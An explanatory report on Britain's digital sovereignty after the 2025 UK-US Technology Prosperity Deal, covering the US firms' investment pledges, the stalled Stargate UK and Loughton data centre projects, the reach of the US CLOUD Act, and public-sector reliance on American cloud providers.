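# Digital sovereignty and Britain's reliance on US technology firms after the 2025 Technology Prosperity Deal

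## What the deal promised and why people disagree about it

The Technology Prosperity Deal is a memorandum of understanding between the United Kingdom and the United States on artificial intelligence (AI), civil nuclear power and quantum technology. President Donald Trump and Keir Starmer, then prime minister, signed it on 18 September 2025 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house, during Trump's second state visit to Britain. That same week, technology companies, nearly all American, pledged to invest about £31 billion in Britain. Most of the money was for compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the data centres and power they need.

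The argument that followed was about digital sovereignty, which is a state's ability to control the digital systems it relies on and keep them running even if a foreign firm or government objects. Supporters thought Britain was getting infrastructure it could not have paid for alone. Critics thought it was becoming more dependent on Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, and through them on the US government.

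### What the two governments signed

The published text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spending money. Nearly every promise in it is a statement of intent. Either government can end the arrangement by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on another date. The memorandum takes effect "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, the two governments' May 2025 tariff agreement, so a trade dispute could delay cooperation on technology. By July 2026 the deal was reportedly on hold, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026).

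On AI, the two governments said they would set up joint research programmes between their science agencies, in fields such as cancer medicine and fusion energy, and share time on each country's public research computers. They also said they would advance "pro-innovation" AI policy and promote American and British AI exports that "offer the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", meaning the layers of technology that an AI service needs. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, government bodies that study the most advanced models, would exchange staff and work on common ways of measuring what models can do.

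Even supporters of the deal criticised its lack of detail. Lentini and Adam (2025) wrote *The US-UK Technology Prosperity Deal* for BritishAmerican Business, a transatlantic trade body that welcomed the memorandum. They counted 27 commitments and complained that these lacked clear timelines and measurable targets. They also found nothing on data governance or cross-border data flows, and thought this omission would make several commitments harder to meet. According to *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?*, a critical essay on the American law and policy site Just Security, the technology secretary Liz Kendall confirmed that the deal did not cover the digital services tax, Britain's levy on large online firms.

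The memorandum has no clause on who will own or control the new data centres. It does not contain the word "sovereign", and the only independence it mentions is from Russian nuclear fuel.

### What the companies pledged

The widely reported investment pledges "do not form part of the deal itself", the law firm Hogan Lovells wrote in *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* the day after the signing. The memorandum therefore gives Britain no means of holding a company to its pledge. The UK government had published the list of pledges two days before the signing, in *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery*.

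| Firm | Pledge | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22bn | AI infrastructure and running costs over four years, including a supercomputer at Loughton with the British firm Nscale |
| Google | £5bn | Capital spending, research and engineering over two years, including a data centre at Waltham Cross |
| CoreWeave | £1.5bn | AI data centres, one of them in Scotland with the British firm DataVita |
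| Salesforce | £1.4bn | Expansion of its UK business through 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | over £1bn | AI compute, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500m | Data centres for businesses |
| Scale AI | £39m | A larger London headquarters, over two years |

These sums come to about £31.4 billion, which matches the official total of "more than £31 billion". Microsoft accounts for 70% of it. Not all of the money is for building, because Microsoft's figure includes "ongoing operations" and Google's includes spending on Google DeepMind, its London AI laboratory. Ministers credited the total to American firms, though AI Pathfinder is British.

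The contribution of Nvidia, the American company whose chips most of these projects would use, is harder to measure. Ministers said it would work with partners to install 120,000 advanced chips in Britain, up to half of them through Nscale, but put no price on this. In *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector?*, Pia Hüsch and Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, listed £11 billion from Nvidia beside the Microsoft and Google pledges. Those three figures alone add up to £38 billion, well over the official total. The £11 billion probably includes chips that Microsoft, Nscale and others will pay for, in which case adding it to their pledges counts the same hardware twice.

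A day later, ministers announced a much larger total, £150 billion, in the UK government's *Record-breaking £150bn investment unveiled during US State Visit*. This covers American investment of every kind, including warehouses, bank offices and the conversion of two Boeing aircraft in Birmingham. It includes the American technology pledges, so adding the two totals together would count those pledges twice. The largest item by far is £90 billion from the investment firm Blackstone, spread over a decade. The total excludes a separate £10 billion for data centres that Blackstone had already announced.

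Several commentators mistook the larger figure for the amount invested in AI. They include Katja Bego, a security researcher at Chatham House, writing in the Independent; Just Security, which put the investment in the British "AI ecosystem" at $200 billion; and Lentini and Adam, who are sympathetic to the deal. This mistake overstates the AI investment roughly fivefold, though the objections to American control do not depend on the amount.

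The public spending figures in the notes to the same UK government announcement drew far less attention. Britain's public sector already spent about £10 billion a year with American companies, and ministers planned to spend about £60 billion over the next five years, including about £50 billion with technology and defence firms. That £50 billion is more than the technology companies had pledged to invest in Britain.

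### Three tests of sovereignty

Both sides appealed to sovereignty without settling what it meant. In a Commons debate in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science and technology committee, quoted the digital minister's admission that there is "no single internationally recognised definition". A House of Commons Library briefing had used a definition based on an organisation's capacity to make informed choices about its digital future. Onwurah objected that, by this definition, choosing between Amazon and Microsoft for a data centre would count as sovereignty. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, suggested defining sovereign technology more strictly, as technology that a foreign power could not switch off.

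It helps to split the idea into three questions.

1. Location: is the system in Britain?
2. Ownership: does a British firm or public body own it?
3. Control: who can operate the system, and who can switch it off?

A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Google's data centre at Waltham Cross is in Britain, but Google owns it and decides whether it runs. A British company might own a data centre and still need a foreign supplier's chips or software to keep it working.

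Much of the disagreement over the deal comes from people applying different tests to the same facts. In 2025 the American quantum computing company IonQ bought the British start-up Oxford Ionics for about $1 billion. The UK government called this a "flagship example" of collaboration because IonQ would put a research and manufacturing hub in Oxford. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning at RUSI cited it as a case of American companies "scooping up homegrown entrepreneurs". Both descriptions are correct, because the government was considering where the work would be located, while the two researchers were considering who would own the company.

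Even the slogans have this ambiguity. Nscale's chief executive, Josh Payne, said that his firm, "as a UK-based company", showed how Britain could be "makers, not takers" of AI. The Week's *Is the UK government getting too close to Big Tech?* reports that an Nvidia vice-president used nearly the same words about his own company's £11 billion. Payne was at least referring to a British firm, whereas Nvidia's claim makes sense only if having the chips on its territory makes a country a maker of AI.

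### The case for the deal

Ministers argued mainly that the deal would bring growth and access to technology. Starmer said that teaming up with leading companies from both countries would create skilled jobs and lay the foundations for joint leadership in technology. Kendall called the investment a "vote of confidence" in a British AI sector that had produced Arm, Wayve and Google DeepMind. The UK government also said that Nscale's work with American partners would give British businesses the advanced chips they need to compete. This case is strong on the location test, since large amounts of compute would stand in Britain that otherwise might not. It is weaker on ownership, as Kendall's example of DeepMind shows, because that company belongs to Google.

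Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours wider use of data and AI, said leadership among allies is "not a zero-sum contest". In her statement, ITIF's *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal Demonstrates Digital Solidarity, Says Center for Data Innovation* (2025), she argued that Britain gets infrastructure and better AI for its public services, while America gets closer ties to a strong research partner and a wider reach for its own products. Her argument depends on the two countries being allies, because it matters little which country's firms could cut off a service if both governments want the same things.

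The CBI, Britain's main employers' organisation, welcomed the policy and skills provisions more warmly than the headline sums. It thought the announcements could unlock billions in private investment and thousands of jobs, and it liked the prospect of common standards, but it added that businesses would want to see the promises carried out. Among the deal's supporters, the industry body techUK came closest to making an argument about sovereignty. Its *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) suggests that a close partnership gives Britain influence over the technical standards that other countries will follow and makes British supply chains more secure.

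Washington described the deal more bluntly. "The United States is exporting its world-class tech stack," said Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, in the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*. The memorandum refers to American and British exports together, but Kratsios mentioned only the American ones. His emphasis fits the balance of the industry, since Britain has chip designs from Arm and data centres from Nscale but, as Onwurah told the Commons, no large language model of its own. Kratsios supports the deal, but his account makes Britain the customer, which is also the critics' point.

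### The case against

Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister and later Meta's president of global affairs, made the most quoted attack on the deal at a Royal Television Society conference in Cambridge in the week of the signing. His insults, such as "sloppy seconds from Silicon Valley", were repeated most, but BusinessCloud also reported his argument that ambitious British technology companies "have to go to California" because Britain lacks the money to help them grow. He said this one-way traffic leaves the country "a kind of vassal state technologically". He added that the announcements were largely projects already under way, which American firms had sped up to coincide with the visit.

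The official lists partly support that last claim. Google was opening a data centre it had already built, and Blackstone was reaffirming money it had already promised. But Microsoft's pledge, which made up most of the £31 billion, was its largest ever in Britain, and the announcement doesn't show how much of it Microsoft would have spent anyway. Clegg later joined the board of Nscale, one of the deal's main British beneficiaries. In the spring of 2026 he told City AM (*UK is of 'marginal relevance'*) that Britain's sovereignty debate was "slightly dishonest", since nobody sensible would train a large language model there. He still saw "an astonishing level of over-reliance" on American technology, but his remedy had moved towards control, by running freely available models on domestic machines with no data link to an American server.

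Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was more measured. In a Guardian article, *The UK's £31bn tech deal with the US might sound great*, Davies (2025) asked what the companies expected in return. He wrote that places such as Blyth in Northumberland would give up land and grid capacity, and that data centres in the United States had pushed up energy bills while supporting few jobs. He worried more about the opportunity cost, because British firms will "fight over the leftovers" if American ones hold the most profitable layers of AI.

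Davies agreed with Bhatti that American investment need not be zero-sum, and he accepted that Britain lacks the scale to work at the cutting edge alone. He disagreed with her about whether the benefits would arrive without what he called "deft management". He wanted Britain to be a "fast follower" that waits to see which inventions prove useful and then reproduces them cheaply, as he thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown to be possible. He also wanted public computers and datasets to favour small firms and public bodies. Richard Whittle put the ownership objection more simply in The Conversation that October, asking whether the investment should come from Britain if ministers want sovereign AI.

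Bego's objection concerns control and is the most serious one for national security. In *Starmer's tech deal is a national security gamble*, she wrote that Washington had used Europe's reliance on American technology as leverage in that summer's tariff talks, and had done the same in March with Ukraine's access to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. An American government will therefore sometimes force private companies to cut off a foreign customer, and a country that buys more from those companies is more exposed. Bego called what Britain was getting "off-the-shelf sovereignty" and wanted it to use its research base and talent to lead a European effort instead.

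Neither of her precedents involved Britain, so in September 2025 a supporter could fairly reply that such a close ally would be treated better. That reply became weaker in 2026, when the United States temporarily limited access to the newest American AI models, which alarmed Europeans, according to Chatham House. Hogan Lovells, whose lawyers expected the deal to bring growth, had asked at the time of the deal whether a "kill switch" might govern the use of the new infrastructure. Bhatti, the CBI and techUK did not address that question in their first responses.

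The critics also disagreed about whether Britain had a choice. Hüsch and Williams-Dunning asked how sovereign infrastructure can be when American companies fund, design, build and operate it, and on what terms they do so. But they thought Britain had little choice, because its AI plans needed foreign capital and Chinese money was no alternative. They wrote that staying relevant without it "is a success". The Just Security essay argued that Britain had strong research, talent and data, and that nobody had forced it to deepen its dependence, so the deal was a "premature – but not irreversible" sacrifice of sovereignty. The essay concedes that sustained access to American AI laboratories would help Britain. It is less persuasive on what Britain should have done instead, since by its own figures the United States and China hold over 90% of the world's AI supercomputers. Strong research does not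 make up for a lack of computing power, and the European projects that Bego and Davies admired were still at an early stage.

Kendall gave a fuller answer in a speech at RUSI in April 2026. DIGIT's *Tech Secretary Calls for Decisive Move to Back British Tech* quotes her as saying that AI sovereignty is "not about isolationism", but she wanted a "decisive move" towards backing British companies. Government Technology's *Tech secretary calls for greater control over AI to protect national security* reports that she also argued Britain's security now depends on where AI systems are built, how they operate and who ultimately controls them. Her argument went well beyond location and brought her closer to the question Bego had asked seven months earlier.

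## Who controls the "sovereign" data centres

Stargate UK is a good test of Kendall's question about who ultimately controls an AI system, because its promoters called it sovereign from the start. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced it with Nvidia and Nscale two days before the signing at Chequers. OpenAI's models would run on Nvidia's chips, in data centres that Nscale would operate in Britain. All three companies and the government described the result as sovereign compute, meaning compute under national control, but they meant different things by the term.

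### What the promoters meant by sovereign

OpenAI used "sovereign" mainly to mean located in Britain. *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) says the project will let the company's models run on computers in Britain, "particularly for specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters". OpenAI listed public services, finance, research and national security, where rules may forbid sending data abroad. This is inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests. OpenAI did not offer to train models in Britain.

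Nscale had called itself the UK's "only full stack sovereign AI infrastructure provider", according to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*. Ministers also emphasised its nationality, referring to "British firm Nscale" in two press releases on the day of the Stargate announcement. *Data center, Microsoft abandons the Nscale project* (Williams, 2026) recounts that Starmer presented Nscale's planned site at Loughton in Essex as the country's largest sovereign AI data centre, although the customer for its computing power was to be Microsoft.

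Nvidia has promoted "sovereign AI" to governments since at least 2024, and describes it as a nation's capacity to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. That definition leaves out who makes the chips, which suits Nvidia because it sells them. None of these meanings of "sovereign" includes what the control test measures, the ability to keep a service running if an American supplier objects.

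### Stargate UK layer by layer

The plan covered several sites, but OpenAI named only Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside. Ministers placed it in a new AI Growth Zone, an area where the government tries to speed up planning and power for data centres. OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, in the first quarter of 2026, potentially rising to 31,000 over time. Offtake is an agreement to buy capacity, so OpenAI had promised only to consider becoming a customer.

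| Layer | Who controls it | How it fares on location, ownership and control |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Landowner and planners at Cobalt Park | In Britain; OpenAI named no owner for the building |
| Power | Grid companies, under the regulator Ofgem | In Britain and under British regulation |
| Operator | Nscale | British company, which would run the machines |
| Shareholders | Aker, Sandton, Nvidia, a trust linked to Nscale's founder, and others | Largely foreign capital |
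| Chips | Nvidia supplies them | In Britain once installed; future supply is in American hands |
| Models | OpenAI | Would run in Britain; American ownership and control |
| Customers | OpenAI buys from Nscale, and British users buy from OpenAI | Users in Britain; OpenAI decides whom to serve |
| Governing law | Britain, and the United States through its companies | Shared |

The sovereignty claim is strongest for the operator, Nscale. Its headquarters are in London, and Companies House's *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED* confirms that its holding company is on the British register, but its origins and funding are partly foreign. Nscale grew out of Arkon Energy, a cryptocurrency miner in Melbourne, according to The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO*. Bloomberg's *UK's Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reports that the Norwegian industrial group Aker took a 9.3%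 stake in autumn 2025. Nscale listed Dell, Nokia and Nvidia among the other investors in that funding round.

Nvidia has limited power as a shareholder in Nscale because its shares carry no votes. When Nscale filed to list its shares in New York in September 2026, its prospectus put this non-voting stake at more than 5%, according to Yang Chen of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Aker, the investment firm Sandton Capital Partners and a trust linked to Josh Payne, Nscale's founder, also held more than 5% each.

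Nvidia has more influence as a supplier and lender. By November it had committed $2 billion of the more than $3 billion that Nscale was raising in convertible financing, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. That was twice the sum in the first filing, according to *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026). Nscale's total debt had risen from $137.4 million to $5.5 billion in three months. Britain's sovereign provider also depends on Nvidia for chips, but it warned investors that Nvidia had no obligation to "give us priority allocation, favorable pricing or early access to new products".

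Nscale's financing also depends on decisions that Nvidia makes for its own reasons. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day of the November filing, and investors expected the company to slow its dealmaking. The Information, as cited by Dina, reported that the deal with Nscale depended on Nvidia maintaining its pace of investment.

Installed chips keep working if their maker stops selling, but data centres depend on Nvidia for replacements, expansion and software support. The US government exerts control over chips mostly by restricting exports of new ones. OpenAI pointed out that designs by Arm are part of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell series. That is a real British contribution, but it gives Britain no say over who gets the finished chips, and the Japanese group SoftBank controls Arm.

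The claim to sovereignty is weakest for the models. OpenAI would have supplied and updated them and set the terms of use, and its announcement gave no British body a right to the models or to a share of the capacity. If OpenAI had withdrawn, Nscale would still have had working machines and could have offered them to someone else, perhaps to run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But a public service built around OpenAI's models would have stopped until somebody rebuilt it. British law would have applied throughout because the machines would have been in Britain. As a US company, OpenAI would also have been subject to US law, including the CLOUD Act, which governs access to data held abroad.

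### How common this is

An American firm running a data centre in Britain is under both British and US authority, because a state has authority over what happens on its territory and international law also lets it regulate its own companies abroad. The US government can therefore use the firm to reach chips that are already installed, which export controls on new sales cannot do. Many governments nonetheless treat a data centre on home soil as sovereign. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a foreign government could claim legal authority over such a data centre.

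The team used the AI search tool Perplexity during 2024 to look for data centre projects in 193 countries, and checked the entries by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States and together worth about $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services there. Few projects had public chip counts, so the team used investment value as a rough measure of computing capacity.

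American companies tended to run the larger projects. They operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total value. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. Excluding China and its companies, operators from the host country ran 16% of the AI projects, with 19% of the value.

The estimate is rough because the researchers could not identify any operator for 53% of projects, which make up 36% of the value. The American share of the sample's value could therefore be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The sample is also skewed towards publicised projects, and the search prompt included specific questions about "sovereign compute" and partnerships with large companies. Data collection ended a year before the Technology Prosperity Deal.

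Stargate UK would do well by this measure because its operator is British. Loughton would probably count as partly American because Microsoft was to use the site for its own computing services. The measure does not cover a British operator's possible dependence on a foreign chip supplier and a foreign model, which is the most doubtful thing about Stargate UK.

The Sovereign AI Index, published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, covers more of these layers. It found that national data centres mostly move a country's exposure to another layer of US technology. Stargate UK fits this finding closely, since replacing an American cloud operator with Nscale would have reduced one dependence but left Britain reliant on Nvidia and OpenAI.

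### What happened to the two sites

OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It had been due to explore taking the first 8,000 chips in the first quarter of that year. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), OpenAI said it would go ahead when conditions such as "regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. The article added that OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before an expected stock market listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* named copyright as the main regulatory concern and suggested that wider uncertainties might also lie behind the decision. That is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

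The project may never have been far advanced. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently not visited the key site before announcing the scheme (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). According to a longer summary of the Guardian's findings by the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), official records released under freedom of information law showed no meeting between the local authority in North Tyneside and either OpenAI or Nscale. The summary also cited unnamed people familiar with the planning, who said officials had hurried the two companies into a partnership because they needed a large announcement for Trump's visit.

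Anonymous insiders may want to shift the blame for a failed project, so their account of who pressed whom may be unreliable. The missing meetings are harder to dismiss. Nscale replied that its chief commercial officer had visited North Tyneside but did not say whether the visit included a meeting with officials. OpenAI repeated its April statement, and no restart had been reported by early December 2026.

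The plan for Loughton was firmer. Nscale was to spend £2 billion on the site and install 23,040 Nvidia chips, drawing 50 megawatts (MW), for what Microsoft called the country's largest supercomputer. But in August 2026 Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* described delays to the site's 90 MW grid connection, though Nscale still hoped to open in 2027. Sifted reported that the company was discussing on-site fuel cells with Bloom Energy, a Californian firm. By October Nscale had learned that the grid connection, due at the end of 2026, would not come until the 2030s.

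The Telegraph reported on 18 October that Microsoft had pulled out, but gave no reason (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO*). The withdrawal left Loughton without its only publicly announced customer, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Microsoft at first declined to comment. Williams reported that a spokesperson then said the decision concerned a single site and the company remained committed to its partnership with Nscale. The power delay is an obvious possible cause, but neither company has said it was the reason.

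Nscale said it remained committed to Loughton and was looking at other power sources and British sites. Ingham (2026) reports in *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* that the company called the problem an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said it did not affect its other contracts. Nscale's agreements with Microsoft are worth $44 billion and run until 2033, and the two companies are still working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. In Portugal alone, Nscale has agreed to install more than 66,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft, nearly three times the number planned for Loughton.

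The two stalled projects made up most of Nscale's share of the September 2025 promises. Loughton and a full-size Stargate UK would together have used about 54,000 of the 60,000 Nvidia chips that ministers had said Nscale might install.

Data centres are also running late outside Britain. Nscale's main Norwegian site was six months behind schedule in October, with 6.4 of its planned 30 megawatts running, and the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 26% of data centre capacity was late in 2025. But Britain's queue for grid connections is especially long. According to Ofgem figures cited by Ingham, offers to connect large electricity users rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, with data centres accounting for at least 80 gigawatts. Ofgem has proposed a refundable fee of up to £712,500 per megawatt to discourage speculative applications. Britain has more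 authority over power than over any other layer, but power is what has delayed Loughton.

### The public alternative

Britain already had an AI supercomputer that does better on the three tests than Stargate UK would have. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is publicly funded and opened in full in July 2025. The university runs it for researchers, who can bring their own models, so no American company decides who may use it. It still relies on US firms for hardware, since Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with about 5,400 Nvidia chips.

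Isambard-AI is also small. It draws about 5 MW, while a cluster used to train a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, draws 130 to 180 MW. Loughton would have had ten times Isambard's power, but less than half of what frontier training needs. At Loughton's ratio of chips to power, Stargate UK's 31,000 chips would have drawn roughly 67 MW. Neither Loughton nor Stargate UK would have let Britain train a model to rival OpenAI's, regardless of who owned the data centres.

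The government has since committed more public money to sovereign AI. Its Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million to back British AI companies, and a separate £1.1 billion plan addresses hardware, which Isambard-AI gets from Nvidia. But the two total £1.6 billion, which is less than Nscale's budget for Loughton and about 5% of what the technology companies pledged.

Defenders of the deal can fairly reply, much as Hüsch and Williams-Dunning did, that foreign capital and Nvidia's chips are the only quick way to build serious computing capacity in Britain. The evidence supports them on chips, since even the state's supercomputer runs on Nvidia hardware.

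Foreign capital has a mixed record of delivering data centres in Britain. Google opened its own at Waltham Cross, but the two projects that ministers advertised as sovereign have been slow. A public body trying to build a 50 MW site at Loughton would have met the same grid delay, so their slow progress does not show that the state would have done better. The delays suggest that a grid connection was scarcer than money. Nscale has no trouble finding customers for the same chips in Norway or Portugal.

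How much this matters depends on what Britain wants the capacity for. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that smaller powers cannot keep up with the leaders in training frontier models, because the cost grows two to three and a half times each year. They think control over inference, data and deployment is within reach. Stargate UK was aimed at inference, but OpenAI would have kept control of the models.

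Better terms might have changed that. In 2025, ministers could have asked for guaranteed capacity for public services, or the right to run other models on the machines if OpenAI left, in return for incentives such as growth-zone status and help with power. OpenAI's announcement mentions no such condition.

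## Data stored in Britain, US law and the cost of leaving US clouds

British public bodies were relying on American cloud services long before the Technology Prosperity Deal. The usual reassurance about those services is data residency, a guarantee that data stays in a given country, but this leaves three risks. A US court could order the provider to disclose the data. The provider could stop serving the customer, because of US sanctions or for its own reasons. The customer could also find it too expensive to leave. Commentators often fail to distinguish these risks, although a remedy for one may not reduce another.

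The government does not always require its own data to be stored in Britain. Guidance from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in early 2025 lets public bodies use clouds hosted abroad for reasons of "resilience, capacity and access to innovation", as Computer Weekly reported. The department also said that foreign services can be cheaper.

### How a US order reaches a British data centre

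The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. US investigators served the company with a warrant for them in 2013. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not reach data held abroad. Congress passed the Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court had ruled. It requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States.

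US prosecutors can seek emails stored in Britain if the communications or computing provider that holds them is subject to US jurisdiction. Microsoft plainly is, so prosecutors could seek a British company's emails from its data centre in London. A British cloud company with enough business in America might be subject to US jurisdiction too. To get the contents of emails, prosecutors normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that they contain evidence of a crime. The legal requirements for getting basic account details are lower.

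The Act deals with criminal investigations, although Verdict, a business technology site, described it as giving American intelligence services access to data. Those agencies have a separate power under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them target foreigners abroad without a warrant for each one.

For the Act to apply, Microsoft must also have "possession, custody, or control" of the emails, a phrase the Act does not define. American courts generally ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain the material, and some also ask whether it could do so in practice. A US parent company that can retrieve files from its British subsidiary's servers will usually meet either version of the test. Neither version depends on where the servers are, so storing data in Britain offers little protection against disclosure.

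Microsoft could contest the order. The Act gives a provider 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change it, if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure could break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. The judge can do so only after finding that disclosure would break that law and weighing the interests of both countries. Only governments that have a data access agreement with Washington can qualify. Britain has one, so providers can use this route for British customers. The Act does not offer it for French or German customers, though American judges can also consider conflicts with foreign law under older legal principles. The challenge fails if British law permits the disclosure. The customer may never hear of the order, because a court can forbid the provider to mention it.

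The UK–US data access agreement, in force since October 2022, lets authorities in each country send orders directly to providers in the other when investigating serious crime. American orders under the agreement may not target people in Britain, British companies or public bodies. But the agreement leaves other legal powers intact, so US prosecutors can serve an ordinary domestic warrant on Microsoft without invoking it.

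Britain has used the agreement far more than America has. The US Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that British authorities had sent more than 20,000 requests in two years, while American authorities had sent 63. One likely reason is that American companies hold so much of the data that both governments want.

Encryption can limit what a provider can hand over, depending on who holds the keys. If the keys are stored in the provider's systems, the provider can often unlock the data. If a customer encrypts files before uploading them and keeps the keys elsewhere, the provider holds only scrambled text, and the CLOUD Act creates no new power to make it decrypt that text. But most cloud software has to work on readable data. A service that searches emails or summarises documents must unlock them first, even if it fetches the key from the customer's equipment each time. Some chips can shield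 data from the cloud operator during processing, but not every service supports them. Customer-held keys also do not hide account records, such as who contacted whom and when.

### When the provider stops the service

The best-known case of withdrawal involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Trump administration sanctioned the court in February 2025, and its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, later lost access to his Microsoft email account, according to Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet?*. The court has since moved to openDesk, office software that the German supplier ZenDiS built on open-source code.

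Campaigners and Microsoft disagree about how much the ICC lost. Open Rights Group's *Digital Sovereignty Cybersecurity Bill Briefing* (2026) refers to "the switch off of Microsoft services" to the court on the administration's orders. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court. By its account, only the sanctioned official lost his email, and the company was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection.

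The legal mechanism in the ICC case was US sanctions, not the CLOUD Act. Sanctions forbid American companies to provide services to the people they name, and encryption doesn't help because a customer who holds every key can still be left without working software. A provider can also withdraw service on its own judgement. Verdict notes that Microsoft expelled an Israeli intelligence unit from its cloud for storing millions of Palestinian phone calls there. Washington is very unlikely to impose sanctions on a British ministry, but the ICC case gave governments a reason to ask how long they could manage without Microsoft.

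### What the providers say they can guarantee

Microsoft has been fairly open about what it cannot guarantee. Documents released in 2024 show that it told Scottish policing bodies it could not guarantee that data in its public cloud would stay in Britain. Computer Weekly reported that in 2025 Scottish forces using Microsoft 365 still did not know which countries might hold their data, and that Microsoft would not tell them. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that it had never happened.

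Microsoft says it examines each government request for customer data, rejects those without a valid legal basis, tries to send investigators to the customer instead, and tells the customer when the law allows. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, says that since it began counting in 2020 it has disclosed no business or government content stored outside America to the US government. The providers also point out that European rivals with American operations can receive the same orders, and argue that their own size makes customers safer. Ukraine, for instance, gave up data residency to protect its sovereignty in 2022, when it moved government data to American clouds abroad so that Russian missiles could not destroy it.

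This is good evidence that orders for government data are rare, but it cannot establish what would happen in a serious dispute between the two governments. The companies do not claim otherwise.

The hyperscalers now sell "sovereign cloud" products to customers who want more control over their data. Microsoft offers a version of its public cloud in which staff living in Europe supervise remote access by its engineers, and customers can keep their encryption keys on their own hardware. It has also promised European governments that it will challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It sells software that customers can run on their own premises for more sensitive work, and it supplies technology to clouds that local companies operate in France and Germany.

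Warren O'Driscoll of the IT services company NTT Data told Verdict that hyperscalers "can't really guarantee" sovereignty without building a new system cut off from outside networks, because so many people in different places have access to parts of the existing ones. A comparison of the options shows that this isolation matters more than whether a product is labelled "sovereign".

| Arrangement | Disclosure under a US order | Withdrawal of service | Lock-in |
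|---|---|---|---|
| Data residency | Little protection, since location is not the legal test | No protection | No effect |
| Customer-held keys | Good for stored files, weaker for data in use and account records | No protection | No effect |
| US cloud with local staff and controls | Unauthorised access is harder, but the US parent is still within reach | A promise to fight in court | No effect |
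| US software on a disconnected local system | Good, if the supplier has no access | Keeps running until it needs updates or new licences | Remains |
| British provider using open standards | Good, if it has no US parent or operations | Good against US sanctions, but the provider may fail | Lower |

Even Britain's Ministry of Defence, which has a large budget and strong reasons to want control, chose an American supplier for its sovereign cloud, giving Google a £400 million contract.

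### How much the public sector depends on US clouds

*Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that 95% of British public bodies spent money on hyperscale cloud, or 99% if software that runs on those clouds is included. The figures come from Computer Weekly's earlier analysis of 2023/24 spending data from the procurement analyst Tussell, which covers more than 1,100 public bodies. They show that nearly all of these bodies use the hyperscalers but not how much each one spends, so a council that spends a few thousand pounds counts the same as the Home Office.

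The same analysis put spending on hyperscale cloud at £9.9 billion, more than half of the £17.7 billion that the public sector paid its 150 largest technology suppliers. This is probably far too high, because most of the money went to resellers such as Capgemini and Softcat, and the £9.9 billion counts everything they received, including consultancy fees. A government blog post, *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025), puts public spending on cloud at more than £1 billion a year. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, found that British customers, public and private, spent £10.5 billion on cloud infrastructure and platforms in 2024. That total excludes finished software such as Microsoft 365, but the public sector is very unlikely to account for nearly all of the spending it covers.

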